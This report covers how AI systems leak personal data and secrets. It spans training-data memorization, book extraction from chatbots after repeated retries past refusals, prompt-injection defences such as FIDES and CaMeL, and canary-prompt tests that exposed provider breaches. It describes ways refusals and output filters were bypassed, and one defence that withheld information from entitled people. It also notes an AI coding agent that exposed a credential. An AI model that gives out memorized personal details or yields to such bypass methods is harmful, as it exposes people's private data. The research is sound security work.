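In the tests above, the researchers put the secret into the model's context. An assistant can also give out details that nobody supplied in the conversation, because the model learned them in training or the product looked them up on the web. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a small test in which either was possible. Novak, a journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number to follow up an MIT Technology Review article by Eileen Guo about chatbots that give out real phone numbers.

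ChatGPT gave Matt Novak an old home address and a phone number he had used for many years before he moved to Australia, and warned that it couldn't tell whether the number still worked. Both were in a PDF of a records request he had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. When he asked for another number for a Matt Novak in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

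Claude refused, even after Novak claimed that he had once been given the number and had forgotten it. Grok refused despite his pleas that it was a matter of life and death. Perplexity withheld the number but gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini also withheld it but gave two email addresses that he has published himself. When Novak typed in a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. The other four refused to answer that question.

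This was one journalist asking about himself, and his article includes no response from the companies, so it can't establish how often each product discloses such things, but it does show that the wording of a question matters. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, by the US privacy group EPIC, describes asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused, "at least immediately," but the question named nobody, so there was no address to give. ChatGPT did give an address when Novak asked for a particular person's.

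### Looking a number up and recalling it

ChatGPT probably didn't learn Novak's number in training. He says it did a search, and the details match one obscure document. Perplexity also seems to have been reading web pages. It printed the words "email protected" in place of his email address, which Novak took for censorship. A common website tool shows those words to programs that collect addresses, so Perplexity may have copied them from a page.

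If an assistant finds a phone number by searching, taking down the page should eventually stop the disclosure. But if the number is in the model's weights, taking down the page has no effect until the company trains a new model, and the current model may keep giving out a number that its owner dropped years ago.

Often nobody outside the company can tell where an assistant got a phone number. According to Novak's summary, Guo's article assumes that the numbers come from training data. Guo's cases include a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports a similar case in Spain, where an engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months that were meant for pharmacies and other businesses. A model with no number for a pharmacy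 can still make up a plausible one, and plausible numbers often belong to somebody. But both assistants gave out the same engineer's number, which is hard to explain by chance. They more likely shared a source, which could be a web page they looked up or a text both companies trained on.

Researchers can tell whether a personal detail came from training when they control the whole system. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) studied models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, and looked for contact details from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's mail. Before attributing any of these details to the model, the researchers scanned all 1.8 million lines of the text the documents came from and found none of the addresses or numbers they were looking for. The text contained 14 strings that looked like phone numbers, but most were book identification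 numbers.

### How a phone number gets into the weights

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the real next token in some passage a little more likely. For most text, learning general patterns is enough to improve the prediction. Those patterns don't help predict the last four digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can improve only by storing something specific to that passage. One adjustment has a tiny effect, but the adjustments add up if the same line appears on hundreds of pages.

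Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorization means that the weights hold a piece of training text in some form. Extraction means that the model writes it out. A model can't reproduce text from its weights that it hasn't memorized, but it may have memorized a great deal that nobody has extracted.

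A model's output can match its training data even if the model hasn't memorized it, because the user may have just typed the same text or the text may be a common phrase. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends also running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data, to see how much a model reproduces by prediction alone.

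To show that a model has memorized something as short as a phone number, researchers need the training data to check against, and large AI companies don't publish theirs. The best evidence about personal details therefore comes from small research models, while for commercial products it comes from tests with books.

### Emails, phone numbers and guesses

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. They picked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from that data, gave each model the words that came just before each one, and checked whether it continued with the exact address or number. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, did so for 13.6% of them, and the smallest did so for 2.7%.

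The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. Email addresses are far more common in the data. They also often contain a name and a company already mentioned in the surrounding text, so the model may have partly guessed some of them. It reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers, and an area code can suggest where someone lives.

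These figures are close to the worst case, because the person asking rarely has the exact words that preceded the detail. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared that situation with ordinary use on three open models. Given the opening of a training document, the models reproduced 4 to 57 times as much training text as they did when given everyday sentences. With no prompt, or a single common word, they often reproduced at least as much as with the document's opening. Most of that text was software licenses, code and templates, which appear many times in the data.

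Text is most at risk when it is repeated in the training data and the model is large. Somebody whose phone number appears in every online directory is probably more exposed than somebody whose number is on one page. Rare text is not safe either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test that gave the open model GPT-J-6B the same prompt 5,000 times. The prompt named nobody, and the replies contained on average 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails in its training data.

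The same paper warns that a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something shaped like one, which makes some alarming results hard to interpret. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 gave a precise birthday every time the researchers asked for one, and a consistent email and home address more than half the time. A model that made up a date each time would also score 100%, and a model can keep repeating the same wrong address. To show a leak, the researchers have to check the answers against people's real details.

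### Book text from models that had refused

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT, although its developer had trained it to behave as a conversational assistant. The longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which also tested whether newer products would reproduce whole books. Cooper was then working for Microsoft, which competes with some of the companies tested.

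Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, and if it did, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many variations of the request. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

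| Model | Attempts before it began | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied at once | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

If the formula for repeated attempts applies here, GPT-4.1's figure suggests a chance of roughly one in 5,000 per attempt. That would protect well against a person typing by hand, but a program can easily make 5,000 attempts.

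GPT-4.1 refused again at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers found that it could refuse a request and then fulfill the same one after a delay. They recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

Most of the experiments produced much less text than the Harry Potter runs, usually under 10% of a book. The method failed on all four models for one novel and, as expected, for another published in July 2025, after the models were trained. Because the researchers chose different settings for each model, they warn against using the results to rank the products. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product by the end of November 2025. But the method still worked on some of the systems on December 9, three months after the researchers had told the companies about it.

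### What a refusal leaves in the weights

After a model has learned from its main body of text, companies train it further to refuse certain requests. This training makes a refusal the likely reply, but it doesn't find and delete a book or phone number in the weights.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to show this directly in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Meta has released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. On the researchers' measure, the earlier version could reproduce up to 92% of a book, and the assistant version between 10.5% and 24.5%. After they fine-tuned the assistant version (trained it further) on novels by Haruki Murakami, its scores on other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

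Cooper argues that these percentages are unreliable because the measure counts any run of five matching words, and the researchers prompted the models with plot summaries that could supply many of those words. One of the paper's controls supports the objection. After fine-tuning on computer-written stories, which should have revealed little, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

The weaker claim still holds. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorized earlier, and that the longest passages in the study, of up to about 460 words, are genuine. The paper now includes a breakdown of matches by length, which Cooper had complained was missing. In the tests across authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten. But for GPT-4o and the children's novel *Coraline*, passages of 50 words or more covered 69% of the book. So for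 a few popular books, the models had memorized long passages that they withheld when they refused.

Companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and a customer who uses it to improve a writing assistant has no reason to think about what training data it might also cause the model to reveal. That data could include personal details, although these experiments tested only books.

### Taking a detail out again

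The surest way to remove a phone number from a model is to delete every copy of it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. For a large model, this is far too expensive to do after every complaint. Anyone who has downloaded the old model can also keep using it, and the new one may still find the number by searching the web.

Cleaning the data before training is much cheaper. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymizing it aggressively, but the filters are crude. Their own detector, an improvement on earlier ones, flagged about 1.28 million US phone numbers in Pythia's training data, but they estimate that only about 278,000 were real. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would mostly delete part numbers and other harmless digits. *Leak It* (2026) recommends removing duplicates and training with differential privacy, a method that limits how much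 any one document can affect the finished model. Differential privacy generally makes the model somewhat worse, and it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

Machine unlearning is meant for that situation. The developer adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if the text had never been in its training data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. It is hard to tell whether this has worked. If the model no longer gives the number in reply to the original question, it may have lost the number or merely become more likely to refuse. To find out, a tester has to try other wordings, supply the text that surrounded the number, and fine-tune the model on something unrelated to see whether the number comes back. Llama's assistant version would have done quite well on the first kind of test, but it did badly on the last.

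Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove memorized text either. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version trained on 30 billion more tokens, and found that word-for-word reproduction of long passages from the original data fell "only modestly." A third of the extra training came from the original collection, which may have reinforced some text the model would otherwise have lost. This experiment and the Llama one show that a developer shouldn't assume unlearning has succeeded because the model no longer produces the text unprompted. They don't show that unlearning fails, since neither used a method designed for it.

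This leaves output filters. Google's filter for copyrighted works returned empty replies for several well-known novels in Liu and colleagues' tests, and lowered some of Gemini's scores. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Gemini also stopped returning text at times, but changing the request and the settings got it to continue. For some models, keeping each reply short was enough to avoid the filters, which suggests that they looked for long matches within a single reply.

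Such a filter works poorly for phone numbers because they are short. Blocking every phone number would also stop the assistant from giving out a pharmacy's. To block only private numbers, the company would have to keep a list of them, or at least a coded version, and so retain the details that people want it to forget. Because the number is still in the weights, the filter has to catch it in every answer, including one that splits the digits or spells them out.

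## Blocks enforced outside the model

A filter that scans answers for a phone number has to recognize the number in whatever form the model writes it. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, avoids that problem by tracking where text came from instead of what it looks like. The software labels data when a program reads it, gives the same label to everything the program makes from that data, and checks the label before the program sends anything out. Microsoft's FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, both released in 2025, apply this method to AI assistants. In both, ordinary program code makes the final decision, so persuading the model doesn't change it. Anthropic's probes, by contrast, estimate whether text looks malicious and sometimes miss it.

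### How a label follows the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which each label has two parts. One part lists the people who may read the data, and the other shows whether the data came from a trusted source. An email from outside the company is untrusted because its sender could have put a prompt injection in it.

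When the assistant reads a file, the software attaches the file's label to the text. The model mixes that text with everything else in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. FIDES therefore assumes that all of them did. If the model writes something after reading two documents, the new text may go only to people allowed to read both. FIDES also treats the new text as untrusted if either document is untrusted.

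The model can propose an action, such as sending an email, but a separate program decides whether it happens. For a message to recipients R, based on n documents, the program requires

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

which means that every recipient must be on every document's list. A second rule covers actions such as payments, which go ahead only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

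### A salary summary for an outside recruiter

Suppose a payroll clerk asks the office's AI assistant to summarize the salary sheet and email the summary to a recruiter at another company. Only the clerk and the head of payroll may read the sheet.

| Step | Who may read the text in the context |
|---|---|
| The clerk types her request | Anyone |
| The assistant opens a public job advertisement | Anyone |
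| The assistant opens the salary sheet | The clerk and the head of payroll |
| The model writes the summary | The clerk and the head of payroll |
| The assistant proposes an email to the recruiter | The recruiter is not on the list, so the program blocks the email |

The clerk could now explain that the recruiter is helping with an audit, or ask for averages only. This might persuade the model to write a different summary, but the label would be the same because the model has still read the sheet. The program doesn't read her explanation or the summary. If she splits the figures between two emails, both carry the label. A new session doesn't help either, because the software attaches the label again when the assistant reopens the sheet. In the formula for repeated attempts, p is zero, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0)^100 = 0.

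All this assumes that the company strictly enforces the rule about readers. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a Microsoft follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let an outgoing message through if it passes either of the two rules. The recruiter would then get the summary, because the clerk is a trusted user and the software treats the sharing as intentional. This is sensible protection against prompt injection, where the user is the victim, but it doesn't stop a user who is leaking data.

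FIDES also doesn't check what the assistant shows its own user unless the company turns that check on. Leaving it off is harmless if the assistant can open only what the user can. But a payroll assistant that answers the whole company from one shared account would need the check on every answer.

### Planning without reading

If an assistant reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted, so it soon can't do much. FIDES and CaMeL both reduce this problem with an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. One model plans the work and can use tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The planning model refers to the text by a placeholder, so it can order "email the summary to Julie" without seeing the summary.

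CaMeL's planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each piece of data carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a rule written for each tool allows or denies the call. The plan can't change in response to what a file contains. FIDES is more flexible, because its planning model may open a placeholder and accept tighter limits on what it does next. *SPA* (2026) compares rules written for each tool with rules based only on labels. Rules written for each tool can express requirements that labels alone can't, but the guarantee then depends on each rule being correct and complete.

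In FIDES, the second model can also return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which is too short to hold a planted instruction. A company may let such answers through, but this is riskier for secrets, because 17 yes-or-no answers can identify any whole-number salary up to 100,000 (2^17 is 131,072). The employee would regain the advantage of asking repeatedly, so the company would have to limit how many of these answers she can get.

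An assistant's actions can reveal information even when no labeled text leaves. If the assistant books a meeting with the finance director only when a team is over its pay budget, a colleague who sees the booking learns something about pay. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every visible action after the assistant had read anything confidential.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

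Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the assistant reads. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The researchers counted successful attacks by hand because AgentDojo's automatic scoring marked some blocked attacks as successful. The last four columns show how many ordinary tasks each agent completed without attacks.

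| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack, but average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. FIDES did better than the ordinary agent under the same rules, which averaged 42%. Many of the lost tasks were ones the rules are supposed to block. In several banking tasks, for example, the assistant has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Other failures came from GPT-4o misusing the placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning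 model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered in advance every place an attack could come from. A real company doesn't have a complete list of those places.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because real products usually ask a person to approve risky actions. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, they measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each design finished without any approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES, which asks only when an action breaks a rule, finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It shows the model the labels and rules so that the model can take them into account when planning. It also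 lets a user approve a source once instead of approving every action based on it. Their argument is good for companies that require approvals, but weaker for those that would otherwise let the agent run freely.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL differently in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent put text from a web page or database into its message to another agent, which treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. When the researchers sent data and instructions through separate channels, no attack succeeded. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, co-wrote the original CaMeL paper and works for a security company.

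Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no measured benefit for the stronger model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt would probably succeed more often than this fixed set of attacks. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

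Neither this test nor AgentDojo provides much evidence about keeping secrets. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive data, so their results come only from separating the planning model from untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) likewise found that models running CaMeL without those rules resisted all 105 attacks it tried. Since the attacks fail without the rules, they can't show whether the rules work.

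### When the person asking is the attacker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests confidentiality in simulations where an outsider asks somebody's assistant for facts about a third person, such as a medical diagnosis. The outsider doesn't use prompt injection. The strongest earlier defense was a set of written instructions telling the model to verify who was asking and get the third person's consent.

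Those instructions worked well against urgent pleas and false claims of consent, with about 2% to 3% of the sensitive facts leaking. They failed when the request was disguised. When the outsider presented it as joint work on a shared document, 52.2% of the facts leaked because the model didn't recognize that the consent rule applied. Another method got the assistant to reveal facts through its choice of which records to leave unchanged, and 75.6% leaked.

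The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, checks every message and shared document before it goes out. It gets each record's owner from the mail and file systems, so the model doesn't have to judge what is sensitive. Leakage fell to 0.5% for the shared document and 2.3% for the unchanged records. The results were similar with three models running the assistant.

FlowSeal still relies on model judgment when the recipient is unknown. A separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked." It doesn't receive the conversation, so a pretext there can't influence it, but it can miss paraphrased data. A leak is therefore unlikely but possible, and repeated attempts could again increase the risk.

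Shim and colleagues tried replacing that model with a fixed rule that blocked everything sent to unknown recipients. Leakage was 1.3%, but the assistant completed none of its harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and nobody answered requests for permission. With the checking model, it completed 72.4%. With the best defense based on written instructions, it completed 75.9% but leaked far more.

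FlowSeal did worse when sharing was appropriate. In another test, where the person concerned was willing to consent, it passed on the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with between 61% and 86% for the other defenses. FlowSeal seems to have asked for consent too rarely, so some people entitled to the information never got it.

### Keeping the data away from the model

The simplest measure is never to give the model data that the requester isn't allowed to see. Access control already does this when payroll restricts its folder, and a salary that never enters the context can't appear in a refusal or a story. Nobody has to track labels through the model's writing, and the measure only hurts useful tasks that need the missing data.

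This protects the salary from the employee but not from the recruiter. The payroll clerk is allowed to read the sheet, so the assistant can open it for her, but something still has to check where the summary goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of access rules that let each account open only what it needs.

A company can also withhold data from a model even when the user is allowed to see it, as Copilot's DLP policy does. Another blunt measure lets the model read the data but restricts the features that could send it out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the setting also turns off other features,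 including agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort an answer, according to the OpenAI help page that Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

Microsoft has begun moving FIDES from research into products. In May 2026 it added the system to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for its coding assistant. In one scenario, an outsider posts a message in a public software project, asking the assistant to copy information there from a private project. With labels, the program can detect that private text is about to go to a public page.

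### Labels that are wrong, missing or too strict

A fixed rule enforces a label even if the label is wrong. If somebody in payroll marks the salary sheet as readable by the whole company, the program will always let the assistant send it to any employee. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the labels and rules are correct.

A label that doesn't encrypt the file also needs a DLP rule, according to Bertram's *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (2026). Unlabeled files are harder to protect. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a rule for Cowork, an assistant that carries out longer tasks. The rule would exclude unlabeled files and emails that software has already classified as sensitive, and Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027.

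Software can lose a label, too. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking has to cover paraphrases, decisions that the data influenced, and memories that last from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant saves "the manager earns 90,000" to its memory as plain text. In the next session that sentence has no label, so the rule has nothing to check. Their tracker found such connections better than FIDES did on 400 test scenarios. However, it runs afterward, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one.

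Labels that follow data everywhere tend to become too strict, because each new document can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it. An assistant that has read files from five departments may be unable to write to anybody. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more can never undo it and proposes three remedies. A person or program with authority can approve one exact message, a trusted program can remove the sensitive details, or the assistant can read the file in a disposable side session that returns only an answer from a fixed list. The paper's system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The contact author works for Archestra, a vendor in this market.

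The payroll clerk may still read the summary after the program blocks the email, so she can copy it and send it to the recruiter herself. Information-flow control stops only the assistant from sending the summary, though it can give the company a record of the blocked attempt.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarized anyway

A rule can also fail to run even when the rule and the file's label are both correct. This happened in early 2026, when Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarized some emails that customers had labeled confidential, although they had set up a DLP policy to keep Copilot from processing them.

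Microsoft confirmed the fault, which customers first reported on January 21. Office 365 for IT Pros quotes a February 3 advisory, CW1226324, that attributes it to a "code issue." The policy failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, so the fault lasted at least two weeks and probably about three, or longer if it began before customers reported it.

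The damage was limited because the user had written these emails. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). The notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service (NHS). TahawulTech reports that the NHS told BBC News the contents stayed with the people who wrote the emails and that no patient information was exposed.

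Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact." That is fair for the access controls, which kept other people out, but hard to accept for the DLP policy, which was meant to keep Copilot away from these emails and failed. The emails' text entered the model's context and came out as ordinary chat text. Any prompt injection that took control of the assistant during those weeks could have accessed them.

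A fixed rule that skips a folder fails for that folder every time, even if the user rewords nothing, whereas a model that refuses 99% of requests fails only now and then, for some users. Timing can cause the same kind of failure. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a single tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. If the program checks only the label that applied before the call, the tool has already emailed the ledger by the time the label changes.

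Faults like these are easy to test for because the correct result is always the same. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that was an obvious folder for Microsoft to test before release. After each update, a customer could repeat the site's test in every folder, using a labeled email about an invented project, without waiting for an advisory.

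## Planted secrets that were used after they left

A company can test its own rules with a labeled email. To check the other companies that handle its prompts, where it can't run that test, it can put a fake password in a prompt and watch whether anyone uses it. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, reported on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that his team had planted secrets in about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. Dragos sells products for securing software supply chains, so it benefits when customers worry about theirs.

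### How the test worked

Many companies that build assistants send each prompt to a host, a company that runs the language model on its own computers. Some send prompts through a router, such as OpenRouter, which passes them to a pool of hosts. Others use a reseller, which sells access to another company's model, often at a lower price. A prompt can therefore pass through several companies the customer has never heard of.

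From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent prompts containing web links, passwords, and keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, along these routes. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the AWS keys were real but opened only empty accounts, where Dragos recorded every action. Moore's team put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. When somebody used a secret, Dragos could look up the prompt that had contained it and the model, router and privacy setting used.

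This design rules out most false alarms, because no legitimate program had a reason to use the keys and they had never appeared anywhere else. They could in theory have leaked from Dragos itself, but a thief there would probably have taken keys meant for every provider, whereas the stolen ones pointed to particular hosts.

Links are weaker evidence than keys, because security scanners and chat programs often open links automatically. A visit to a planted link shows that some system had the link, but not that a person read the prompt. To locate leaks, the team sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared the results. It also traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system that Dragos could not identify.

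The formula for repeated attempts favors the defender here. If a thief copies and uses one request in a hundred, a company that sends 300 planted secrets has a 95% chance of catching the theft. But this assumes thefts are spread evenly over time. In the largest breach Dragos found, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, so the same test a month earlier might have found nothing. OpenRouter now plans to run such checks continuously.

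### Keys that attackers tried within hours

The late October breach exposed a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attackers tried some of them within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. In all, the planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. One attacker seems to have broken into two hosts, because keys sent to both were first used at almost the same time, from the same rented server.

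Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. If this interpretation is right, zero data retention would not have helped. Under that setting, a provider promises not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers, but an intruder who copies a prompt on arrival doesn't need the provider to store it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had the setting switched on.

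None of the three hosts knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The hosts were also processing real customers' requests at the time. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied those too, which is hard to doubt because they evidently couldn't tell the planted prompts from real ones. Nobody has published a count of the customers affected.

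Other people read the prompts without breaking in. Some resellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price and used ordinary request logging to collect whatever customers sent. Someone on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Dragos also found a router that was passing some traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers. The operator says it has stopped.

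Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* reports that another research team identified 28 malicious routers, 17 of which used AWS keys that the team had planted.

### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos's post also described a Chinese AI developer whose systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The rate was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the marking gave no visible protection. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Someone or something in Singapore repeatedly opened the links two to three days after Dragos sent them. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies hosted its models, so the model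 itself was not the cause.

MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and opened some of them to check for threats. It said that it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had found no evidence of disclosure to outsiders in the requests it examined. Automatic scanning could plausibly explain many of the visits. But a link is part of the prompt, and by its own account MiniMax stored links that some customers had asked not to have kept.

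Scanning doesn't explain one of the links. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent it, somebody posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the rest. KBY Technologies takes this as proof that the whole prompt was in storage, but a stored list of links would also explain it. The people in the chat may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint, which would be fairly innocent, but the link was still available to them more than three weeks after the request.

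MiniMax's statement did not mention the Feishu chat or address attempts to download private software code named in prompts. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* says Moore observed these attempts after the mass opening of links stopped on October 22. It isn't clear who made the attempts or whether they got anything.

Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centers in Singapore to avoid having customers' data processed in China. It has now stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and has told customers who used three of the models to treat any secrets they sent as exposed.

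### What the providers admitted

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) says that the testing showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (individual model services it can send requests to), some only as a precaution. The statement also links to announcements by three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarizes what they admitted.

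| Provider | What went wrong | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was handling requests sent through OpenRouter | October 21 to 22, possibly until November 8 |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself | May 28 to November 11 |

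ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which cites the technology site BleepingComputer, also name these three as the providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter has not confirmed the names. They may not be the three breached hosts in Dragos's report, because Novita describes its own mistake, not a break-in.

Novita's mistake shows that zero retention can fail to protect text even when no hackers are involved. For more than five months, customers who may have picked Novita to keep their text away from MiniMax were sending it there. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Moore explaining that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop." The first company can keep its promise to store nothing and still send the text to another company that made no such promise.

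The experiment provides much less evidence about the large developers. The reported leaks involved hosts, resellers, routers and MiniMax, and none of the companies named so far is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Moore advises customers who can't run a model themselves to deal directly with a major provider, which suggests that he trusts those companies more. But the test itself could not clear any provider, because a planted key reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. A provider that stored every prompt but never used the keys would have gone undetected. Techno-Science also fairly points out that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

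### Who can delete the text

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an assistant to tidy a note that contains the manager's salary and the password to the payroll database. The company that made the assistant bought access to a model from a reseller, which uses a router. The table shows where the note goes from there.

| Where a copy may be | Who can delete it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's chat history | The clerk or her employer |
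| The reseller's request log | The reseller |
| The router's records | The router, which can stop using a host but can't erase the host's copy |
| The host's stored prompts and logs | The host |
| Another company to which the host forwarded the request | That company |
| An outside service that helps the host with analytics or support | That service, usually at the host's request |
| The computer of an intruder or a curious reseller | Nobody but the person who took it |

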